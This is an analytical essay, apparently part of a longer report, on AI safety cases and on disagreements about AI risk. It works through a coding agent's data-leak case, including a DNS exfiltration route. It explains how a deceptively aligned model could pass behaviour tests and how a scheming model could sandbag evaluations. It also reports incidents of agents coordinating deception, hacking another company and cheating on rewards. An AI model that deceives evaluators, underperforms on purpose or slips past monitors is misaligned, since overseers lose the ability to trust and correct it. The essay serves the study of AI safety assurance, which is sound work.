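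| Label | Element | Statement | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | This coding agent will not leak customer data in this deployment | |
| C1 | Context | A "leak" means that a customer's record reaches anyone outside the company | G1 |
| A1 | **Assumption** | The cloud company that runs the machine is honest | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Show that every route out of the sandbox is closed to customer data | G1 |
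| J1 | Justification | The company's past leaks all involved data leaving a machine | S1 |
| A2 | **Assumption** | Network connections and submitted code are the only routes | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | No customer data leaves through network connections | S1 |
| A3 | **Assumption** | The package service passes nothing on to the outside | G2 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Test log: the firewall blocked 500 of 500 connections to unapproved addresses | G2 |
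| G3 | Goal | No customer data leaves in submitted code | S1 |
| A4 | **Assumption** | The scanner recognises customer records even if the agent has encoded them | G3 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Test log: a scanner found 200 of 200 customer records planted in code | G3 |

The safety case assumes that the package service passes nothing on, an assumption much like one that turned out to be false at OpenAI. Without it, the firewall log no longer shows that customer data can't leave over the network. The log is still accurate, but it covers only unapproved addresses, and the firewall has to approve the package service. The top-level claim also loses its support, because the strategy depends on every route being closed. The claim about submitted code keeps its support, because the scanner doesn't depend on the package service.

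A claim that loses its support may still be true. The agent might work for years without leaking anything, but the company would no longer have a good argument that it won't leak.

The same exercise for all four assumptions gives this:

| Assumption removed | No leak over the network | No leak in submitted code | No leak at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company is honest | Needs rechecking | Needs rechecking | Unsupported |
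| There are only two routes | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| The package service passes nothing on | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| The scanner recognises encoded records | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The second row is the easiest to overlook because all the test results and both smaller claims still hold. But DNS lookups could be a third route, as they were in the ping attack on Claude Code, in which case the company has closed only two of the three routes.

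The first row shows a weakness of GSN. The assumption about the cloud company is attached to the top goal, so it formally applies to everything below. A dishonest cloud company could read the sandbox's memory, but this has no obvious bearing on whether the scanner works. The diagram doesn't show this difference, so if the assumption fails, the reader has to recheck both smaller claims and work out which of them depended on it.

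In every row, a false assumption also leaves the main claim unsupported. If each of the four assumptions had a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 81 percent (0.95⁴), even if the tests were perfect. With forty such assumptions, it would fall to about 13 percent, although the safety case would probably look more thorough.

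### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence offered doesn't establish the claim, which may still be true.

The case above has a rebutting defeater. Like most companies, this one doesn't run the language model itself, so the agent sends whatever it reads to the model developer's servers. When the agent opens a customer's record to reproduce a bug, the record reaches someone outside the company. That is a leak by the definition in C1, and it happens during normal work, without an attacker.

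The company could remove this objection by redefining a leak to exclude disclosures to suppliers under contract. That would add the model's developer to the trusted computing base without changing the agent. None of the four assumptions mentioned the developer, so removing them one at a time could not have revealed the problem.

An undercutting defeater would arise if the engineers had run the firewall test on a copy of the sandbox with last month's rules. The live firewall may be fine, but the test is poor evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which engineers had validated the method for judging test results only against an earlier version of the system.

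They recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure of the evidence's weight, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a working firewall passes the test 98 percent of the time and a faulty one 5 percent of the time. A pass then has a weight of 0.93/1.03, or about 0.9. If the test ran on the old copy, a pass is 98 percent likely whether or not the live firewall works, so the weight is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on real cases and prefer rough judgments such as "low" and "high", but the question is useful without the arithmetic.

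Evidence can also be relevant but insufficient. A firewall that blocked all 500 test connections could still let through about 0.6 percent of attempts.

GSN has an extension for drawing such challenges, and reviewers can also challenge a challenge. SCSC warns reviewers to challenge the right part of the diagram. In the firewall example the log is accurate, so if a reviewer challenged the log, an engineer could truthfully defend it without addressing the real problem. The reviewer should challenge the arrow between the log and the claim.

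### Defeater Cards

After someone finds a defeater, it can be hard to remember why it mattered. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a one-page form for each defeater. After reviewing 46 papers, they chose six questions for the form: what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when it arises, where it arises, and how engineers will deal with it. The form also has fields for the assumptions behind the defeater and for the risk that remains after a fix.

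The first case study concerns drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. The safety argument was that the drone reliably detects other aircraft because it combines radar, a camera and radio signals, and one sensor can make up for another. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify errors they share, and the drone then alternates between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

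Limiting the camera's angle deals with glare, but not with radar clutter or partly hidden objects, which the card also lists as causes. The card does record that some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

The second case study is a molecular program, a set of DNA strands designed to register the order in which chemical inputs arrive. Its designers had derived the timing tolerances from idealised conditions, and the timing drifted in laboratory experiments. Engineers adjusted the chemical concentrations and the length of the segments where strands bind, and the card lists the problem as "mitigated". But the fix allows segments five to seven units long, which includes the lengths of six and seven at which the fault had appeared. Later tests came within 5 percent of the predicted timing, and a reviewer should ask whether most of that improvement came from the change in concentrations.

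An outsider can raise both objections after reading one page, which is a good argument for using the cards. There is less evidence that they help in practice, because Gohar and colleagues wrote the cards themselves and left tests with other users for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors make a case look well tested by listing minor objections and leaving out serious ones. A tidy set of forty cards could make such omissions easier to hide.

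### Deceptive alignment

Feakins and colleagues think that people who write safety cases for advanced AI have adopted the name of an established practice but too little of its substance. In their view, these writers mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their safety argument starts with design decisions and continues until the aircraft is retired.

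They also criticise the cyberattack case in *Safety case template for frontier AI* for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between. The argument is where the author would explain why the evidence is relevant, so leaving it out also removes the natural place for the side claim.

Their own example is a GSN case whose top goal is that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two dangers. The model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well during training and testing but has different aims that it would act on later. For each danger, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for each.

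The weight formula shows why deceptive alignment calls for more than a final test. Suppose a well-meaning model passes a behaviour test 99 percent of the time, and a deceptive model that recognises the test passes 97 percent of the time. A pass then has a weight of about 0.01, which is almost no evidence about which kind of model the developer has. If both models passed equally often, the weight would be zero, and no number of such tests would tell them apart.

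Evidence from development could help, because a model can't fake the record of how its developers trained it, but that record doesn't show what the model learned. Monitoring after release might catch a model that acts on its hidden aims, provided the monitor works and the first bad act isn't catastrophic. So Feakins and colleagues are right to ask for evidence from the whole life of the system, but each new piece of evidence relies on a further assumption.

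Their example also has a gap at the top. They say openly that they chose two of many possible dangers, so the two branches can't by themselves show that the system won't cause a catastrophe. A real case would also need the assumption that SCSC uses to illustrate the notation, "All credible hazards have been identified". That might be reasonable for a bridge, but for a new AI model it is probably the most doubtful statement in the case.

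### An inherited safety case

Companies that buy a component often reuse its maker's safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries this for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming for the model the agent uses, Gemini 2.5. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its users don't share.

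Google DeepMind's argument was an inability argument, which tries to show that a model can't do the harm even if it wants to. In outline, it runs:

1. To do severe harm by scheming, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans, and would also need at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that it lacks these abilities.
3. So scheming can't lead to severe harm when Google uses the model internally.

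The first step, that a model needs great stealth, holds only if competent overseers are watching it. Google DeepMind could assume that oversight in its own offices, but a customer who buys the model does not get the overseers with it. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the supposed inability case was really a control case, because its conclusion depended on controls around the model.

The substitution check keeps the model and its test results the same but changes the oversight. At a company with weak code review, a clumsy saboteur might succeed, so the model's lack of stealth would not be reassuring. The meaning of "severe" also changes. Barrett and colleagues take Google DeepMind's threshold to be more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wants to avoid any loss above $10 million, any death, or injuries to more than one person.

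The inability argument holds if the model lacks either of two abilities, though this may provide less of a safety margin than it seems to. The evidence for both comes from the same method, tests that stand in for real situations. The two sets of tests can therefore fail together, as OpenAI's barriers can, for example if the model deliberately underperforms in both.

The team listed 18 defeaters for RobotCorp's case. New controls had superseded one, and the other 17 remained unresolved in some form. Eleven of the 18 target the inability argument. One is that "basic situational awareness" is not defined precisely enough to determine whether a model has it. Another is that an AI might cause harm by methods no human would use, which makes human stealth the wrong standard of comparison.

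The top-level claim in RobotCorp's case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, but nobody derived that number. If 10,000 companies each only just met this target, we should expect about one such harm every three months. Society might not accept that, even if each company considered its own risk negligible.

The team divided the allowance like this:

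| Source of harm | Maximum chance over three months | Who makes the argument |
|---|---|---|
| People acting maliciously | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case, outside the project |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case, outside the project |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

The numbers add up to 1 in 10,000, but three quarters of the allowance depends on arguments the team didn't make. The team also gave all of the scheming allowance to harm from the robots' software, which leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems. The paper says its division of the scheming allowance is unfinished.

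The top claim also depends on a side claim that the team has identified all remaining risks. The defeater recorded against this side claim is that, as employees get used to the agent, they may change their behavior in ways nobody can foresee. The team rates this defeater as severe and thinks more evidence can't resolve it.

A team of four played the roles in this twelve-week exercise, and most of the evidence was still to be gathered. The exercise isn't evidence that coding agents are unsafe. But the team used the list and changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and testing. They also plan to remove the inability argument from any later version.

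### Nimrod XV230

RobotCorp's reviewers were looking for reasons to doubt the case. In the best-known failure of a safety case, almost nobody was.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades.

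BAE Systems had worked with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005 to prepare a safety case for the Nimrod, which was meant to find dangers like this one. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and so treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified.

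Thirty years of flying without a fatal fire of this kind is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the fleet had, for illustration, a 1 in 100 chance of such a fire each year, it would still have had a 74 percent chance of getting through thirty years without one. By the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, the clean record would then have a weight of only about 0.15.

The Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe, which was the conclusion it was supposed to establish. GSN's rules prohibit circular arguments in the diagram, but an author can still believe the conclusion before she starts. That belief affects which fuel leaks she considers worth investigating and when she thinks she has done enough, yet the finished diagram could follow every rule without revealing it.

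### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe will find reasons why it is. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they are trying to show, and to explain away the rest. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis already does.

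According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly, which Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". Done properly, a case grows out of a search for hazards that starts before anyone builds the system. That is true, but if safety cases often go wrong in the same way, even with experienced engineers and plenty of money, the practice itself may be partly at fault.

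Bloomfield and Rushby take the bias more seriously and try to counter it in their method. Authors must search for defeaters and record how they handled each one. They must also ask whether their evidence would look the same if the claim were false, and they can write a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want these checks throughout development because outside reviewers usually review the work only occasionally, and mostly near the end.

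The question about evidence is probably the most useful of these, because even a biased author can answer it. An engineer who was sure that the Nimrod was safe could still have worked out that thirty years without a fire is unsurprising if the yearly risk is 1 in 100. The search for defeaters is more vulnerable to bias. It is supposed to continue until no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion, but somebody has to decide which doubts are credible, and people who think an aircraft is "safe anyway" will stop searching early.

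Leveson's alternative is for engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe. If they fail, somebody must still decide whether they tried hard enough, and the argument that they did is itself a small safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby also want to avoid being so cautious that good systems get rejected. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", but the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

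It makes sense to have one person argue that the system is safe and another try to disprove it. The notation helps the second person. In the coding agent's case, a critic can go straight to the statement that there are only two routes out of the sandbox and look for a third. Without the diagram, she might spend a week checking the firewall log, even though the log is accurate.

A critic has to start from a different baseline to find assumptions the author never noticed. Asking where the model runs is easy, but it wouldn't occur to someone who thinks of the model as part of the company's own software. A critic who thinks of it the same way won't ask either, even if she is formally independent. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ failed to do the job properly.

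The critic also needs to know enough about the system. Yu and colleagues note that people who write safety cases often assume reviewers know as much as the developers do, when most know much less. Reviewers faced with hundreds of pages may check a case's presentation but not its argument. An outsider may have the right doubts without knowing which parts of the case they apply to, and the insiders who do know have stopped doubting.

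Language models might eventually help, since they can read 500 pages without tiring. Yu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and 2025 review safety cases, and found them useful as assistants but not good enough to replace people. Some of the models' comments were too general to act on, and others were made up. Today's models are much better and may do less of this, but engineers still have to spend time dismissing any made-up defeaters, as OpenClaw's maintainers do with false bug reports.

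## Talking past each other in wider debates about AI risk

Unlike those who write safety cases, people who argue in public about whether AI endangers humanity seldom list their assumptions, and they often answer claims their opponents never made.

### The Munk debate

In June 2023, four scientists met in Toronto for a public Munk Debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", meaning roughly a threat to humanity's survival. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against.

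LeCun suggested that there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem. He assumed that the engineers who build advanced AI would do their job well, which is a trusted baseline applied to people. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to admit the threat so that somebody would solve it. These positions are closer than they sound. Someone who takes a dam's regular inspections for granted will say that it is no threat to the town below, while someone asking for money to pay the inspectors will say that it is. Both may expect the dam to burst if nobody inspects it.

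The disagreement between LeCun and his critics was partly about the phrase "existential threat" and partly about engineering. If we drop the phrase, as in Chalmers's test, they still disagree about how an AI built to LeCun's design would behave. LeCun thinks he knows, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient, mainly by choosing the right objective for it. His critics think this design would produce an AI that pursues its own ends. LeCun could no longer take the solution for granted if he lost confidence in the design, and his critics would have much less to fear if they came to trust it.

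The motion does not specify a date or a kind of AI, but all four speakers argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive or whether language models would lead to it. Mitchell saw no existential risk in the foreseeable future. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2080 could accept that and still vote for the motion, just as people call climate change a threat because of what it may do by 2100.

Mitchell also warned that talk of existential risk distracted from present harms such as misinformation and bias. This argument assumes that the risk is too small to deserve the attention, and that attention to it leaves less for other problems. The second assumption is partly true, since a researcher has limited time and a foundation can spend a grant only once. But it is equally true of any two problems, and it doesn't affect whether the motion is correct. Without the first assumption, "distraction"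 is the wrong word, because both problems would be serious and people would have to divide their attention between them.

The speakers also drifted into policy. Someone can think AI might kill everyone and still oppose a ban on large training runs, perhaps because they expect the ban to fail. Listeners who assume that admitting the threat commits them to a ban have a reason to deny the threat.

### AI ethics and AI safety

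The complaint about distraction was already familiar. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harm the AI industry was already causing.

*Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the usual picture of two camps is misleading. In this stereotype, "Ethics" cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and sees these as social problems, while "Alignment" cares about human extinction and sees it as a technical problem.

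They think the root difference is arguably the probability each side gives to AI agents that nobody can control. Alignment researchers generally expect such agents to become possible eventually, while Ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Each side leaves this premise out of its best-known complaint. Critics in Ethics say Alignment has "hijacked" the conversation, which is fair if the danger isn't real. Alignment researchers compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, which assumes the danger is real.

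The same premise affects how the two sides judge each other's honesty. Someone who is sure that uncontrollable AI is impossible sees a company founder who warns about it as a salesman exaggerating his product's power, while someone who expects it within ten years sees a professor who dismisses it as reckless. Bristow and colleagues list the assumption of good faith among the things that depend on the estimate of risk. Much of the hostility may therefore come from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but not all of it, because some Ethics researchers also say that companies punished them for raising concerns.

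The camps differ in their values too. Bristow and colleagues describe Alignment's research agenda as mainly utilitarian, since it aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. The Ethics camp gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

The substitution check suggests that the difference in values matters mostly when the estimated risk is neither high nor negligible. Suppose both sides agreed on a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone. The most disadvantaged people would die along with the rest, so both sets of values support trying to prevent it. If both sides put the chance at one in a trillion, few people in either camp would spend much on prevention. Between these extremes, someone who counts future generations may put a small chance of extinction ahead of definite harm to people alive now.

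The usual vocabulary makes the quarrel worse. Discrimination is called a "short-term" risk, though it will last a long time, and loss of control is called a "long-term" risk, though it may do serious harm within a decade. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes harms such as an arrest caused by a faulty algorithm.

Bristow and colleagues also find that the two camps agree on a lot. Both think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, support regulation, and worry that today's design flaws will be hard to reverse. Many people fit neither camp. Morris (2026), in *VET*, distinguishes four common narratives about AI (hype, doom, denial and normalcy), though this is also a simplification.

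### Two forecasts and a joint statement

In April 2025, two widely read pieces described opposite futures. *AI 2027* describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call those technologies "normal" even though both transformed society, so a reader who takes "normal" to mean "unimportant" is disputing a claim Narayanan and Kapoor didn't make.

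That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. It grew out of a workshop where several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

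Much of the agreement depends on what both sides call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade. The claims "AI is normal" and "AI will change everything" were therefore partly about different systems.

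This part of the agreement doesn't commit the two sides to much, because a machine that can replace nearly any worker is abnormal almost by definition. They also agreed on more substantive points. They all expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. Although they disagree about almost everything after 2030, they agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, which is close to using the compromised baseline as a rule for designers.

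Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team still have different assumptions about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build it in a lab, for example by making language models larger. They think it would need a long period of learning from real-world use, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than their estimates when they published their scenario.

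The two sides also disagree about control. Both want ways to limit AI systems that don't depend on alignment, but *AI 2027* expects these to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it doesn't accept the contained baseline for strong AGI.

Some of the shared expectations already look too cautious. The statement describes AI before strong AGI as unable to operate autonomously for long periods, but eight months later OpenAI's agents were pursuing their own plans for days. The signatories also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029, but it has already done so in mathematics.

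By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had restated one side's position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They say they take recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, seriously, and they now plan to measure progress towards it. But they see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

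Kapoor and colleagues chart the competing views by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles outside the lab seriously. They place themselves in the corner for people who do both. The chart is useful, but it risks treating people who think the obstacles can be overcome as if they had overlooked them. Someone can study clinical trials and factory construction, take the delays seriously, and still expect a superintelligent AI to get around them.

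### The projection problem

Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents could not tell how much they agreed until they specified which systems they meant. Researchers can make a similar mistake about which system is under discussion by applying a threat model written for superintelligent AI to today's language models. Some people in AI safety call this the projection problem.

A threat model may describe an AI that keeps the same goals in every setting, cooperates with other AIs and sustains a long deception. A researcher with this threat model in mind gives a current model a scenario with conflicting objectives. When the model deceives someone, the researcher reports an early sign of scheming. Critics reply that a model that reasons well will reason its way through any scenario, and that its behaviour often changes when someone rewords the prompt. They think the deception shows that training has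 failed to make the model reliable, a real fault that doesn't require the model to have aims of its own.

The same transcript is evidence of scheming if the goal persists across settings and of fragile training if it doesn't. A researcher can partly test whether the goal persists by running the scenario with a hundred different wordings.

The Hugging Face incident makes the critics' case harder to defend, because OpenAI's agents coordinated the kind of long deception that critics had thought current models couldn't carry out. According to METR, though, the agents were mostly trying to pass their tests, a far narrower goal than the lasting ambitions of the AIs in many stories about superintelligence.

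A related objection is that much alignment work still reflects the AI of the 2010s. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind hold this view, according to the institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*. In that decade, researchers imagined machines that maximise an explicit reward, such as Nick Bostrom's machine that makes paperclips whatever the harm. Law argues that a language model is different because, in learning to predict human writing, it must learn what people praise and condemn. His argument is a good reason to revise the old threat model but not to drop it, because developers now train language models with rewards too, and OpenAI found that its rewards had reinforced cheating.

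People also project from present systems onto future ones. A developer may show that monitoring works on a model too clumsy to hide what it is doing, then assume it will work on a much more capable one. Someone else may watch a chatbot fail at a simple puzzle and conclude that AI will never be dangerous. Both take for granted that future systems will share the property they observed.

Companies have commercial reasons to make their current products safe, so a charity that funds the same work to prevent extinction may be paying for something that would have happened anyway. The work could still reduce the risk of extinction, but someone has to argue that its results will carry over beyond current products.

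### Eight weeks of trying to agree

If hidden assumptions caused most of these disputes, people who explained themselves at enough length should end up closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to test this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds.

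The 22 participants spent April and May 2023 estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The sceptics came from an earlier forecasting tournament, and most were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

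| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The groups' medians moved about 5 percentage points closer, but only partly because of the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began.

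Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. The participants read background material, argued on a forum and had regular one-to-one video calls. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as that side did. A few participants still felt misunderstood. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, so an ordinary group might converge more.

### What the best cruxes explained

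The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers might change people's estimates, and collected forecasts on the most promising ones. The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Even this question settled little between one typical pair. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer turned out to be yes, both would become more worried, Yael by much more, and the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If it was no, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22 percent chance of yes. On their logarithmic measure, learning the answer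 should close about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 points. A simple weighted average gives about 1 point.

The 5 percent applies to one question at a time and isn't the share of the disagreement that is about facts. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising answers together. The questions also had to resolve by 2030, while the forecast runs to 2100, so facts that emerge in 2050, for example, could still settle most of the dispute.

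A long list of open factual disagreements can mislead in the opposite way. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2 percent. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference, so knowing the answer would have widened the gap between many pairs of participants.

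Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including the population halving and very low human well-being. Changing the question in this way brought the groups closer together than eight weeks of discussion had.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
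| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. With the wider set of outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and only a third higher over a thousand years. Much of the relative difference between the groups therefore came from limiting the question to existential catastrophe by 2100. In percentage points, though, the gap before 2100 was larger with the wider set of outcomes, at 27 points, and fell to 10 only over the longer period.

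### What has happened since

The collaboration is more than three years old, and AI has improved faster than many of its participants expected. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a September 2025 follow-up, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved.

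This counts against the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They may still disagree with the other group, because most had said faster progress would hardly affect their estimates. For example, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent whichever way a question about AI's coding ability was answered.

One of the 2023 questions came close to describing the Hugging Face incident. It asked whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking. The median concerned participant gave this a 30 percent chance by 2030, and the median sceptic 5 percent. OpenAI's agents did hack another company, but stopping a test may not count as disabling the system. If it does count, the groups' own answers imply median risks of 30 percent and 0.2 percent, further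 apart than their original estimates. Researchers should ask the 22 participants for their estimates again.

Adversarial collaborations among scientists have a mixed record too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of past participants, in which about 34 percent described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Participants rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often learned when it applied and when their opponent's did.

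### Double crux and deep disagreement

There are two well-known accounts of why people can still disagree after explaining their positions. One comes from double crux, a method that the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit, teaches in its workshops. A claim is a crux for one of your beliefs if changing your mind about the claim would also change the belief. Two people look for a crux they share but disagree about, then investigate that claim instead of the original one.

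Rosenberg and colleagues give an ideal example of the method. Alice thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction, and Bob thinks it is 40 percent. They agree that the chance is 90 percent if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and under 1 percent if it doesn't. They therefore disagree only about how likely that transformation is, and their disagreement will be resolved in 2030.

On this account, a disagreement lasts because people haven't found the question that would settle it for both sides, or because nobody can answer that question yet. The *AI 2027* dispute seems to be the second case. Both sides accept that strong AGI within the decade would show the "normal technology" view to be wrong or no longer useful, so they mainly have to wait and see whether it arrives.

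The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had a harder disagreement to resolve, because the two groups' cruxes were mostly different. The concerned group wanted to know whether alignment research would succeed, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal new technologies or real demonstrations of harmful AI behaviour would appear. Answering a question that matters to only one group can change that group's view without bringing it closer to the other's.

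The philosopher Robert Fogelin gave a more pessimistic account in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He thought that ordinary argument needs a shared background of beliefs and of ways to settle questions. A disagreement is deep when the parties differ over that background. Two people can agree on all the biology of pregnancy and still disagree about abortion because they start from different views of what makes something a person. Further reasons don't help, because each side judges them by its own standards. Fogelin thought that if someone did change their mind in such a dispute, something other than rational argument must have persuaded them.

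Some of the 2023 evidence fits this well. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something more intelligent. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to accept.

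The groups didn't trust the same people either. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant's own estimate would fall to 6 percent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all.

Cosmos Institute applies a similar idea to AI debates in general. It argues that the evidence is too thin to settle questions about machines nobody has seen, so people rely on philosophy and political instinct, and that the same temperament tends to produce similar answers to separate questions. For example, someone who favours precaution in regulation is also likely to think that intelligence and good values are independent.

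The two groups in the 2023 disagreement still agreed on some points. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90 percent. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would also rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Both groups would see that finding as bad news, which suggests that they share some standards of evidence.

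We can tell the two accounts apart by how people react when a question resolves. If the sceptics see that finding and raise their estimates as they said they would, the two sides shared enough background for evidence to persuade them. If the sceptics decide that the evaluators measured something trivial, Fogelin's account looks better. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this could easily happen. A worried person told that an AI had "resisted shutdown" might imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic might imagine a technicality in the question's wording.

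### When nothing is hidden

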